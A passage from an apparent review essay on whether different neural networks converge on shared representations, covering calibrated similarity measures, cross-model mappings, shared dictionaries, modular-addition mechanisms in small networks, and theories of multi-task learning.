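Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on such measures even when their representations have nothing to do with each other. One cause is the width of the model, meaning the length of its vectors. If the cat, dog, horse, bicycle and car were spread evenly over four dimensions, all five could be equally far apart. Any pairing of the items would then look like a perfect match, and CKA would be 1. In general, the average CKA for randomly paired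 inputs is

√(Pₓ Pᵧ) / (n − 1)

where Pₓ and Pᵧ are the effective numbers of dimensions the two models use. Neighbour overlap has no such problem, since its chance level depends only on k and n.

The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the models have 32 and 24 layers, there are 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

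Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image is paired with an unrelated text, and repeating the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and take a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score s of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

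They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original kind of data. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that counts only small distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the distances between neighbours did not seem to match either.

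Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the negative half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They point out that the best-matching pair of layers may not be the pair with the highest chance level, in which case subtracting one pair's threshold from the other's score can distort the trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. Gröger and colleagues have therefore shown that the raw CKA trend was poor evidence for global convergence, but not that global convergence is absent.

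### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the collection, which is a fairly large neighbourhood. If the collection contains only a few pictures of cars, those few will be neighbours in both models, whatever each model represents about cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more candidates while still counting ten neighbours. It compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLlama-3B, an open language model. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. With so many candidates, a car's nearest neighbours can be pictures of cars in the same pose in the vision model, and captions about the same make of car in the language model.

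The overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection as it grew. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse to the measure, because ten neighbours out of millions are much closer than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree that the test becomes finer, but they control for its difficulty by comparing models of the same modality. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Two models of the same modality can therefore match at this level of detail, while a vision model and a language model mostly do not.

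This may be because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer descriptions raised the similarity at first, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the similarity between two vision models. On the same images, vision and language matched best when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model. The match fell from 0.75 to 0.55 as they added the rest.

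They also checked whether the trend with capability continues in newer models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. Models with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched DINOv2 better. The trend partly continued when they measured capability with two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a text model with 109 million parameters that matched vision models better than Qwen2.5-72B did, with a score of 0.184 against 0.154. The small model was trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, so text about visible things may matter more than the number of parameters, although its training objective was also different.

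### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour lists, which are local and ignore distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. Its global measure that ignores distances uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the fraction of links that occur in both models' trees. In the five-item example, both trees are the chain cat, dog, horse, bicycle, car, so the score is 1 even though the two models give the horse different neighbours.

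On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and both remained above chance after calibration. You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They multiplied each shared link by a weight

w = exp(−|log dₓ − log dᵧ| / t)

where dₓ and dᵧ are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller t is stricter. At t = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps about 39% of its weight.

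| Strictness | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch makes these figures fall as t shrinks, so the fall was expected. The increase with model size also weakened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, and this result is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that, at both scales, models converge on which inputs are related but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

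Tree overlap is weaker evidence for similarity at the global scale than it looks, because it mostly measures nearest neighbours a second time. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links, which connect clusters, matched more often than chance, but the number of matches did not clearly rise with model size.

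Language models also match one another better in the overall pattern of distances between sentences than in which sentences are closest, at least on ordinary web text. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, correlated the rankings of these distances in 16 models. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only 0.10 over the very closest pairs. Correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of distances, which may explain part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models for descriptions of images of the same class. This does not necessarily contradict the low figure, because the texts were much longer, the models were different, and descriptions of one class need not be each other's closest neighbours.

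Wu and Khosla also tested which properties of a sentence the common arrangement depends on. They changed the sentences for one model and left them intact for the other. Changes to logical scope, such as from "not every student passed" to "every student did not pass", reduced the match more than changes to syntax or to who did what to whom.

### Similar activity on problems that models fail

If models converge on a correct picture of the world, their activity should be most similar where they answer correctly. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models on 800 problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and common misconceptions. They counted a problem as hard if at most four of the 14 smaller models solved it and easy if at least ten did. They used the other two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to check whether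 the results held at a larger scale.

| Comparison between models | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems | 0.897 |
| Easy problems | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |

Overall, the models were more similar on problems they tended to fail. The difference was clear on questions about science and misconceptions, negligible in commonsense reasoning, and reversed in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while other subjects allow several. They offer this only as an explanation after the fact. They point to attention as a possible explanation for the overall pattern. Attention was more spread out over the text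 on problems that fewer models solved, which might make different models' activity more alike, but the study did not manipulate attention to test this.

The exact CKA values are not very reliable, because each group contains only a little over 200 problems while the models' vectors have well over a thousand dimensions. Under these conditions, even unrelated representations score highly. The difference between hard and easy problems is more credible, because neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.645 to 0.584.

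Networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, including when similarity was measured by neighbour overlap. This seriously weakens the case for treating high similarity as a product of learning. An untrained transformer still mixes the token vectors of its input, so texts that share many words, or have the same length, probably produce similar activity in any such network. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less alike.

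The "decision point" is the first layer at which a probe predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The drop in similarity from 0.875 to 0.274 at this point suggests that models read a problem in similar ways but produce answers differently. However, another analysis in the same study gives a similarity of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. It is also unclear why trained models scored only 0.612 in the comparison with untrained ones but at least 0.830 in both difficulty groups.

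Usama and Chang then asked whether models share a representation of their own correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would be right, and applied the probe to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 55% for shuffled labels. But always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time, so the probe transferred very little information beyond how often models succeed.

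Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5% of the models' answers. This test covered only the five problems that all 14 models solved. If every model was included, there were 70 answers, and about one changed. A broader test on problems that at least ten models solved changed 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang infer that the models mostly do not use what they have in common. But a direction that predicts success may track something like the difficulty of the question, which a model need not use to work out the answer. The experiment did not remove what the models share about the content of the problems, so it does not show whether they use that.

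### Maps from one model to another

Another approach is to translate one model's activity into the coordinates of a second model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, did this for 20 pairs, each with a "teacher" model and a smaller "student". They fitted a linear map

h_student ≈ W h_teacher + b

to the activity at the last token of each question. The maps explained about half of the variation in the student's activity on questions about common misconceptions and about 40% on school mathematics problems. Shuffling the questions removed the fit.

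A map fitted on the misconceptions failed on mathematics in all 20 pairs, and a map fitted on mathematics failed on the misconceptions in all 20 as well. R², the proportion of variation explained, averaged −3.83 in one case and −1.73 in the other. An R² of 0 means that the map's squared error equals that of always predicting the average, and −3.83 means that it is almost five times as large. Armstrong and colleagues infer that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate directions in the models.

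Such a result can also have less interesting causes. The constant b and the map W are both fitted to fewer than 600 questions on one subject. If the average activity on mathematics problems differs from the average on verbal questions, b will be wrong for every mathematics problem, and R² will be strongly negative even if the remaining differences between problems translate correctly. The fit is also unreliable for directions that hardly vary in verbal questions but vary a great deal in mathematics. Fitting one map to both subjects, after subtracting each subject's average, would show whether they need separate maps.

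*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports a similar limit with a different method. It rotated the final-layer activity of five models from four organisations into one space, where a sentence's nearest match from another model was the same sentence 91 to 93% of the time. The matching also worked for English sentences with unfamiliar grammar, but not for mathematical or logical notation, and it did not work in the middle layers. Armstrong and colleagues found that rotations alone could not align their models, but the two results are compatible because finding the right sentence among several is easier than predicting every number in its vector.

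Armstrong and colleagues also replaced the student's activity with the teacher's translated activity on questions that only the teacher had answered correctly. This corrected 14 to 50% of the student's answers on the misconceptions, depending on the pair. These are the best results out of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair, so they are inflated in the same way as the best of 768 layer comparisons. How well the map fitted did not predict how many answers it corrected, so it is doubtful that the corrections came from an accurate translation.

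*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has stronger evidence of a common function. Each class in an image classifier has a lens vector, as each word does in a language model. The paper reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models matched approximately after a rotation. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model into a model that describes images, and added it to one region of a picture, the second model named the corresponding object in that region. The same procedure worked with an ImageNet classifier that had never been trained on text, and the rotated vector raised the score of the right class above almost all others. A similarity score could not have shown this, because it does not test what effect the activity has. The evidence covers objects that have names, and it may not extend to relations such as "larger than".

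### One dictionary for several models

A sparse autoencoder is usually trained on a single model, so its features have to be learned and labelled again for each new model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model m has its own decoder and its own encoder, which turns the model's activity into a list aₘ of feature strengths. The models divide text into different tokens, so the method first cuts the text into pieces that end at the same place for all four.

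For each piece of text, the method adds up the four lists, after scaling each to the same length, and keeps the features with the highest totals:

I = TopK(Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

All four decoders must then use the features in I. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are selected, so that researchers can later use the dictionary without running the other three. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its model's activity from another model's list.

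The common dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity when each model selected its own features, compared with 83.1% for four separate autoencoders. Its feature strengths correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separately trained autoencoders whose features were matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues could also attach a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, and the existing labels still applied.

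Some of this agreement comes from the training, which explicitly rewards features that work for several models. The result shows that the four networks can share a description with little loss, but not that they developed these features independently. The transfer of labels is better evidence because training never used the labels, although the main comparison includes only those that passed a test of clarity. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that two models could also converge on a distinction for which people have no word, so a common feature may have no good label.

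### From similarity between models to generalisation within one

Two models can have almost identical representations even if neither model shares any of them across domains. For example, each might represent "larger than" along one direction for numbers and along an unrelated direction for French sentences. The two models' arrangements of all inputs could still match perfectly, with a CKA of 1, yet training on French comparisons might not help either model with arithmetic. The two copies of English that Gaber and colleagues tested had similar structure but practically no transfer between them.

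Separation between domains can even raise the similarity score. If two models both represent mathematics problems far from news stories, that distance affects CKA much more than the details within each subject do. In the comparison of vision and language models on ImageNet, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. A high score on a mixture of subjects may therefore mean mainly that both models separate the subjects.

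One model might use a single direction for "larger than" in numbers, stories and French, while another uses a separate direction for each. The first would generalise across these domains in a way the second would not, and comparing their activity on numbers alone would not reveal the difference.

Comparisons between models are more useful for choosing which directions to test. If researchers find a direction in Qwen that controls comparisons in all three domains, a map fitted only on number problems would give them a candidate direction in Llama. They could then reverse that direction while Llama processes text about suitcases or French cities. If Llama's answers also reversed, this would be evidence that ituses one representation in several domains, because the map was fitted without any data about suitcases or cities. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the maps of Armstrong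 and colleagues also failed outside the subject they were fitted on. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a map fitted on all three domains before concluding that Llama represents the relation separately in each.

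## Small networks in which the cause of sharing can be tested

Researchers can compare finished models such as Qwen and Llama, but they can rarely retrain them with one part of the data changed. With a small network and artificial data, they can write every training example, change one thing, train twenty copies and check whether the internal representations change. Much of this work uses modular addition, because researchers have largely worked out how networks solve it.

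### Adding by rotation

Arithmetic modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6, and counting wraps round from 6 to 0, so 5 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network only memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

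The trained network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. In a version with seven numbers, a would lie at the angle 2πka/7, where the whole number k is called the frequency. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it combines their angles A and B according to the standard identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

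This amounts to rotating the first number by the angle of the second. Each possible answer c then receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b and c differ by a multiple of 7. For 5 + 4, the scores at two frequencies are:

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
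| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency picks out 2, but adding the second raises the lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the lead at k = 1 would be tiny, because the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

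A sum of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The predictions became much worse when any one of the five was removed from the scores, but removing everything except these five reduced the error measure by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the algorithm formed gradually during training, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance then jumped as the network lost its memorised answers. They attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised. This partly explains why training produced the mechanism, and even a partial explanation of this kind is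 missing for almost every representation in a large model.

### How later studies corrected the account

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but researchers have several times revised their account of how the network combines the two numbers.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied addition modulo 59 in a transformer with fixed attention, which can only average the vectors of the two numbers. The average's direction indicates the sum, but its length is proportional to |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is close to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues called this averaging method "Pizza" and the rotation method "Clock". The Pizza network handles such pairs by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite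 on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Neither study explained how the MLP neurons turn their input into the required output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. The average of two numbers lies at half the angle of their sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. Each neuron has its own phase φ, and together the neurons approximate the integral

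∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

taken over a full turn. Here s is half the angle of the sum, t is the angle of the candidate answer, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, the input to the MLP neurons lay on a disc, as in the Pizza network. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the pure Clock form does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this shared algorithm more abstractly. Neurons with the same frequency respond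 to numbers at regular intervals, for example about every fourth number modulo 59. Each group of neurons therefore narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together leave only one.

Researchers took almost three years to reach this understanding of a one-layer network. The rotation account is still accurate enough for the bilingual experiments, which depend mainly on the circle and its frequencies.

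### Two languages that share a circle but not the numbers

Riemenschneider and Frank trained small networks on addition in two artificial languages with separate tokens. The networks represented answers in both languages along overlapping directions, but their representations of individual numbers did not align across the languages.

An ablation shows that both languages depend on the overlapping directions. Riemenschneider and Frank found the eight directions along which the answers in one language varied most, and removed them while the network worked in the other language. Accuracy fell by 98.9 percentage points, whereas removing eight directions taken from a separately trained network lowered it by only 0.1 points. However, when they ran a sum in one language and read the result with the output tokens of the other, the number was right only 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

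The two languages therefore share structure, because both use the same directions, but their content is not aligned, because the same point along those directions does not stand for the same number in both. They are roughly like two clock faces, one on top of the other, with the hours printed in different places. Ablating the whole set of directions affects both languages whether or not their content is aligned, so it cannot be used to test for alignment.

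Addition does not force the numbers to align across languages, because the numbers in one language can be relabelled without making any sum wrong. For example, adding 1 to every input and 2 to every answer turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct modulo 7. All other sums remain correct too, because raising both inputs by 1 raises their total by 2. The sums in one language are therefore equally consistent with a given input token meaning 5 or 6. Multiplying every number by the same factor also keeps the sums correct. Doubling, for instance, turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 3 + 1 = 4.

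All sums remain correct if every input x becomes mx + d and every answer x becomes mx + 2d, where m is any number except 0. Riemenschneider and Frank prove that no other relabelling works. Modulo 113, there are 113 choices for d and 112 for m, which makes 12,656 relabellings. Every answer, including zero, changes meaning under some of them.

This argument shows that a network can add correctly in both languages without matching each number in one language to the same number in the other. It does not establish that the two languages in a trained network differ by one of these relabellings, or even that they use the same frequencies.

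### Which tasks fix the numbers

Other tasks rule out some or all of the relabellings. In subtraction, shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves the answer unchanged, since (a + 1) − (b + 1) = a − b. Multiplying by m changes every answer except zero. Training on subtraction should therefore align only zero.

Picking the larger of two numbers allows far fewer relabellings. The larger of a and a is a, so a relabelling must change inputs and answers in the same way. A shift by 1, with 6 wrapping round to 0, would turn "the larger of 5 and 6 is 6" into "the larger of 6 and 0 is 0", which is false. Only the relabelling that leaves every number unchanged preserves the order.

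Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 networks on each of five combinations of tasks. To test transfer, they trained a simple classifier in one language to recognise whether the answer to a sum or difference was 0, then tested it in the other language. They did the same for the answer 1. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Tasks in both languages | Possible relabellings | Cosine between languages, zero | Cosine, other numbers | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
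|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition, twice under different names | 12,656 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and larger number | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

The results match the predictions closely. Subtraction aligned zero but no other number, and only the property "is it 0?" transferred. The second copy of addition provided more training but no new relation, and it aligned nothing, so the amount of training does not explain the effect. These transfer figures come from tests in which the whole network could change, but the pattern was the same when only the classifier could, so the alignment must have existed before the tests.

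Another experiment removed some of the freedom without adding a task. Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks on addition alone, but gave each number the same vector as an input and as an answer, where networks normally use two different ones. Inputs and answers then have to shift by the same amount, which is only possible if neither shifts, so zero should align between the languages. They ran sums with the answer zero in one language and read the results with the other language's tokens. Zero was the most common reading in 35 of 40 tests in the altered networks, compared with 1 of 40 in the ordinary ones. Changing the architecture therefore had the same effect as changing the tasks, which makes the relabelling explanation much more convincing.

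The larger-number task aligns the two languages less exactly than one would expect from the cosine of 0.84. When Riemenschneider and Frank read one language's answers with the other's tokens, they got the right number only 12.5% of the time. The two languages' representations may match on a number's rough size but not on its exact value. The transfer tests wouldn't reveal this, because 0 and 1 are the smallest numbers and rough size is enough to distinguish them from most others. Researchers could check by comparing the direction for 50 in one language with the directions for 49 and 51 in the other, or by testing transfer with the question "is it 50?".

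Individual networks also varied more than the averages show. Of the 20 networks trained on subtraction, 11 matched zero with zero in both directions between the languages, and the other nine did so in only one. In the opposite direction, those nine usually matched zero with one particular wrong number, so their translation was consistent but incorrect.

Riemenschneider and Frank also selected which networks to keep, requiring at least 98% accuracy on new pairs in every task and language. They needed 72 runs to get 20 such networks for addition with the larger number, although most of the rejected networks missed the threshold only narrowly.

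The relabelling argument only partly explains why a network would share representations between the languages. A network could learn both tasks perfectly and still keep a separate direction for each number in each language. Ruling out the relabellings leaves only one correct correspondence between the languages, but something else in training must favour using it. A theorem on training with many tasks addresses a related question.

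### Facts stated in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when a model stores a fact once for two languages and when it stores a separate copy for each. They invented people, each with a place and year of birth and death. Each "language" was a set of sentence patterns made of random tokens, but names, cities and years were the same in both, so "Berlin" had the same meaning in both from the start, unlike the numbers in the arithmetic experiments.

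The training text stated some facts, called parallel facts, in both languages. It stated the others in only one language, and the researchers tested the models on these in the other. The models were transformers, typically with about two million parameters. All the models recalled over 99% of facts in the language of training, even with an unfamiliar sentence pattern. Recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

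To measure whether a model had one representation or two, Blum and colleagues calculated a unification score:

U = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the model's activity on sentences that state a fact in one language, and Y is its activity on sentences that state the same fact in the other. The function sim gives the average cosine between them. If sentences about Alice's birthplace have a similarity of 0.9 within each language and 0.6 across languages, the score for that fact is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A score near 1 means that changing the language changes the model's activity no more than changing the wording does. An untrained network also scores about 1 because it has not separated the languages, so the score is only informative once the model has learned the facts.

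Across training runs, the correlation between this score and recall in the other language was 0.97. Models that later failed to transfer differed from the good models early in training. They went through a phase in which they represented sentences in the same language similarly, even when the sentences stated different facts.

More parallel facts led to more unified representations and better recall. Blum and colleagues propose that this is partly because parallel facts make a text's language less informative about the facts in it. If Spanish texts mention people from Madrid more often, a model can use the language to guess the city before it has learned where any particular person was born, so it learns to separate the languages early.

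One experiment tested whether the connection between language and content affects recall across languages, without adding parallel facts. It started from text with few parallel facts and added the same new facts in two ways. One version made each city and year equally common in both languages, and the other increased the existing differences in frequency. Recall across languages was worse in the second version, although both had the same number of examples. This is good evidence that the connection matters in its own right.

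They also varied how easily a model can tell the languages apart. They split the text into single letters, so that both languages used the same tokens. One version had all sentence patterns in lower case, while the other had one language's patterns in capitals, which made every letter a clue to the language. For the same share of parallel facts, models recalled facts across languages better in the lower-case version.

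Capitals make the languages easier to distinguish, but they also remove the letters the languages had in common. The loss of those letters could also explain this result, since shared letters may encourage shared representations. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping all the text in lower case and marking each sentence's language with a special token.

Blum and colleagues changed the data and then measured both the representations and recall, so their experiments show that the data affect both. The experiments are weaker evidence that unified representations cause the better recall. Intervening on the model's activity would test this, for example by replacing its representation of one person with that of another, in the first language's format, while the model answers in the second language.

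A single model can also share some facts across languages and not others. One model recalled years perfectly across languages, but not cities. The experiments cover only direct recall, so they do not show what happens when a model has to combine several facts.

### From small networks to large models

These experiments establish the causes of sharing only in the networks the researchers trained. In a large model, many more tasks compete for the same components, and a mechanism learned for one task may come to perform another.

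Months provide a direct test because they wrap round after December, as numbers do in modular addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 by ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. Based on the small networks, one would expect it to rotate August by half a turn instead, because its representations of the months form a circle.

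Part of the small-network account carries over. The model computes the sum with periodic features, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than the twelve months. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for all the tasks they tested. This is a clear case of a mechanism shared across domains, and neither the circle of months nor the small networks gave reason to expect it. A likely reason for the sharing is that the training text contains far more ordinary sums than questions about months, so the model already had a way to add, whereas the small networks had nothing to reuse.

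The relabelling argument may not hold outside modular arithmetic. Ordinary sums of whole numbers do not wrap round, and this alone rules out every relabelling except the one that changes nothing. In natural text, the relations between common words probably provide far more information than is needed to determine their counterparts in another language. If so, the question for large models is whether training uses this information.

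Gaber and colleagues' experiments with two copies of English suggest that shared relations often don't align content, even where they should. The copies had a similar structure and contained all the same relations, yet practically no facts transferred. Blum and colleagues' account seems to fit better, since separate token sets make the two copies trivial to tell apart. But the two arithmetic languages were just as easy to tell apart, and their numbers aligned once the network had to pick the larger number.

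Neither explanation alone accounts for both results. The difference in repetition might matter. The arithmetic networks trained on the same few thousand sums 50,000 times under strong weight decay, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text once or a few times.

In large models, the evidence on how easily languages can be told apart is only correlational. Blum and colleagues measured how many tokens English shares with other languages in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The more tokens two languages shared, the more consistently the models answered factual questions in both, with an average correlation of 0.69. But languages that share tokens with English often also share its alphabet and many names, and have a large presence on the web. When the source language was Japanese or Chinese, shared tokens explained less than 1% of the variation.

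Riemenschneider and Frank predict that rarely mentioned things and languages with little text will align less reliably, because the text contains too few relations to identify them. The weaker Serbian results in Karne's study of Gemma fit this prediction, but they could also be due simply to too little training on Serbian.

Researchers could test the two explanations by adding invented companies to a bilingual training text and mentioning each one equally often in both languages. For half of the companies, the text would describe many different relations, such as their owners, products, rivals and locations. For the other half, it would repeat the same relation in different words. If the first group's representations aligned better across the two languages, the variety of relations would matter. If both groups aligned equally well, the number of mentions would be the more likely cause.

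## Theories of why training produces shared representations

The experiments with two artificial languages do not explain why a network would use one representation for both languages when it could keep two. Theorists have tried to derive shared representations from more general premises. Their four main arguments start from the tasks a network has to solve, the statistics of its data, the probabilities it outputs and the goals it can achieve.

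### Many tasks that depend on the same variables

Suppose an animal judges options by the food and water they offer, giving more weight to food when it is hungry and to water when it is thirsty. To judge well in every state of hunger and thirst, it must have some estimate of both amounts. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) formalizes this intuition as a theorem about neural networks.

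In this setting, each situation has D hidden variables, written as a vector x. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of x, each scrambled by the same fixed function. This function may be complicated, as long as it never turns two different measurements into the same input. The network then answers N yes-or-no questions at once, each about whether c·x > b, where c gives the weight of each variable and b is a threshold.

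With two variables, food x₁ and water x₂, every option is a point on a plane and every question is a straight line across it. An ideal network gives the probability p that the option lies on the "yes" side. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then after t measurements

p = Φ(k√t / σ)

Here k is the distance from the line to the best estimate of the option's position, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An estimate far from the line gives a confident answer, and one close to the line gives a probability near 50%. The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who knows p, t and σ can calculate k. With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, an ideal network might give these answers:

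| Question | Probability of "yes" | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Is x₁ > 0? | 84% | 0.10 |
| Is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ > 0? | 84% | 0.10 |
| Is 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ > 0? | 69% | 0.05 |

The answer about food alone places the estimate on the line x₁ = 0.10. The answer about 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ places it on another line, and the two lines cross at x₁ = 0.10, x₂ = 0.05. The last answer fits the same point. It adds nothing if the probabilities are exact, but extra questions help average out the errors of an imperfect network. A phone can find its position from its distances to several masts in a similar way.

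The network computes its answers from its internal activity, so any information in the answers, including the estimate of x, must also be in that activity. This conclusion requires at least as many questions as variables, with lines that point in enough different directions to determine all the variables. It also requires some noise, because without noise an ideal network is certain of every answer, and distances can no longer be recovered from its probabilities.

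Vafidis and colleagues also prove that if the network uses the usual S-shaped function to turn its final activity into probabilities, a linear probe can recover the estimate almost exactly, because that function closely resembles Φ. Another of their proofs shows that if there are many more random questions than variables, the directions for different variables are nearly at right angles.

They tested the theorem on small recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry activity forward, and on one-layer transformers. They froze each trained network and fitted a linear probe to recover x from its activity, using options from three quarters of the plane. In the remaining quarter, the probe explained 96% of the variation in x for the recurrent networks, compared with 97% when fitted on the whole plane. Because the networks themselves had trained on all four quarters, the test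 shows that they represent the variables in the same way across the plane, but not that they can handle new kinds of situation.

Vafidis and colleagues then varied the number of questions and the number of variables. The probe performed poorly when there were fewer questions than variables and improved once there were at least as many. From that point on, it was almost perfect in transformers but improved more gradually in recurrent networks with many variables. Recurrent networks trained on 3 questions with extra noise did as well as networks trained on 12 questions with less noise, although the extra noise made them less accurate during training.

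Training on many tasks has a similar effect on networks that process images. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on ten artificial tasks at once, using three sets of images. On almost every measure, these networks separated the factors that make up an image, such as shape and position, better than networks trained on any one of the tasks. The effect of this separation on performance differed between the image sets, so its usefulness is less clear.

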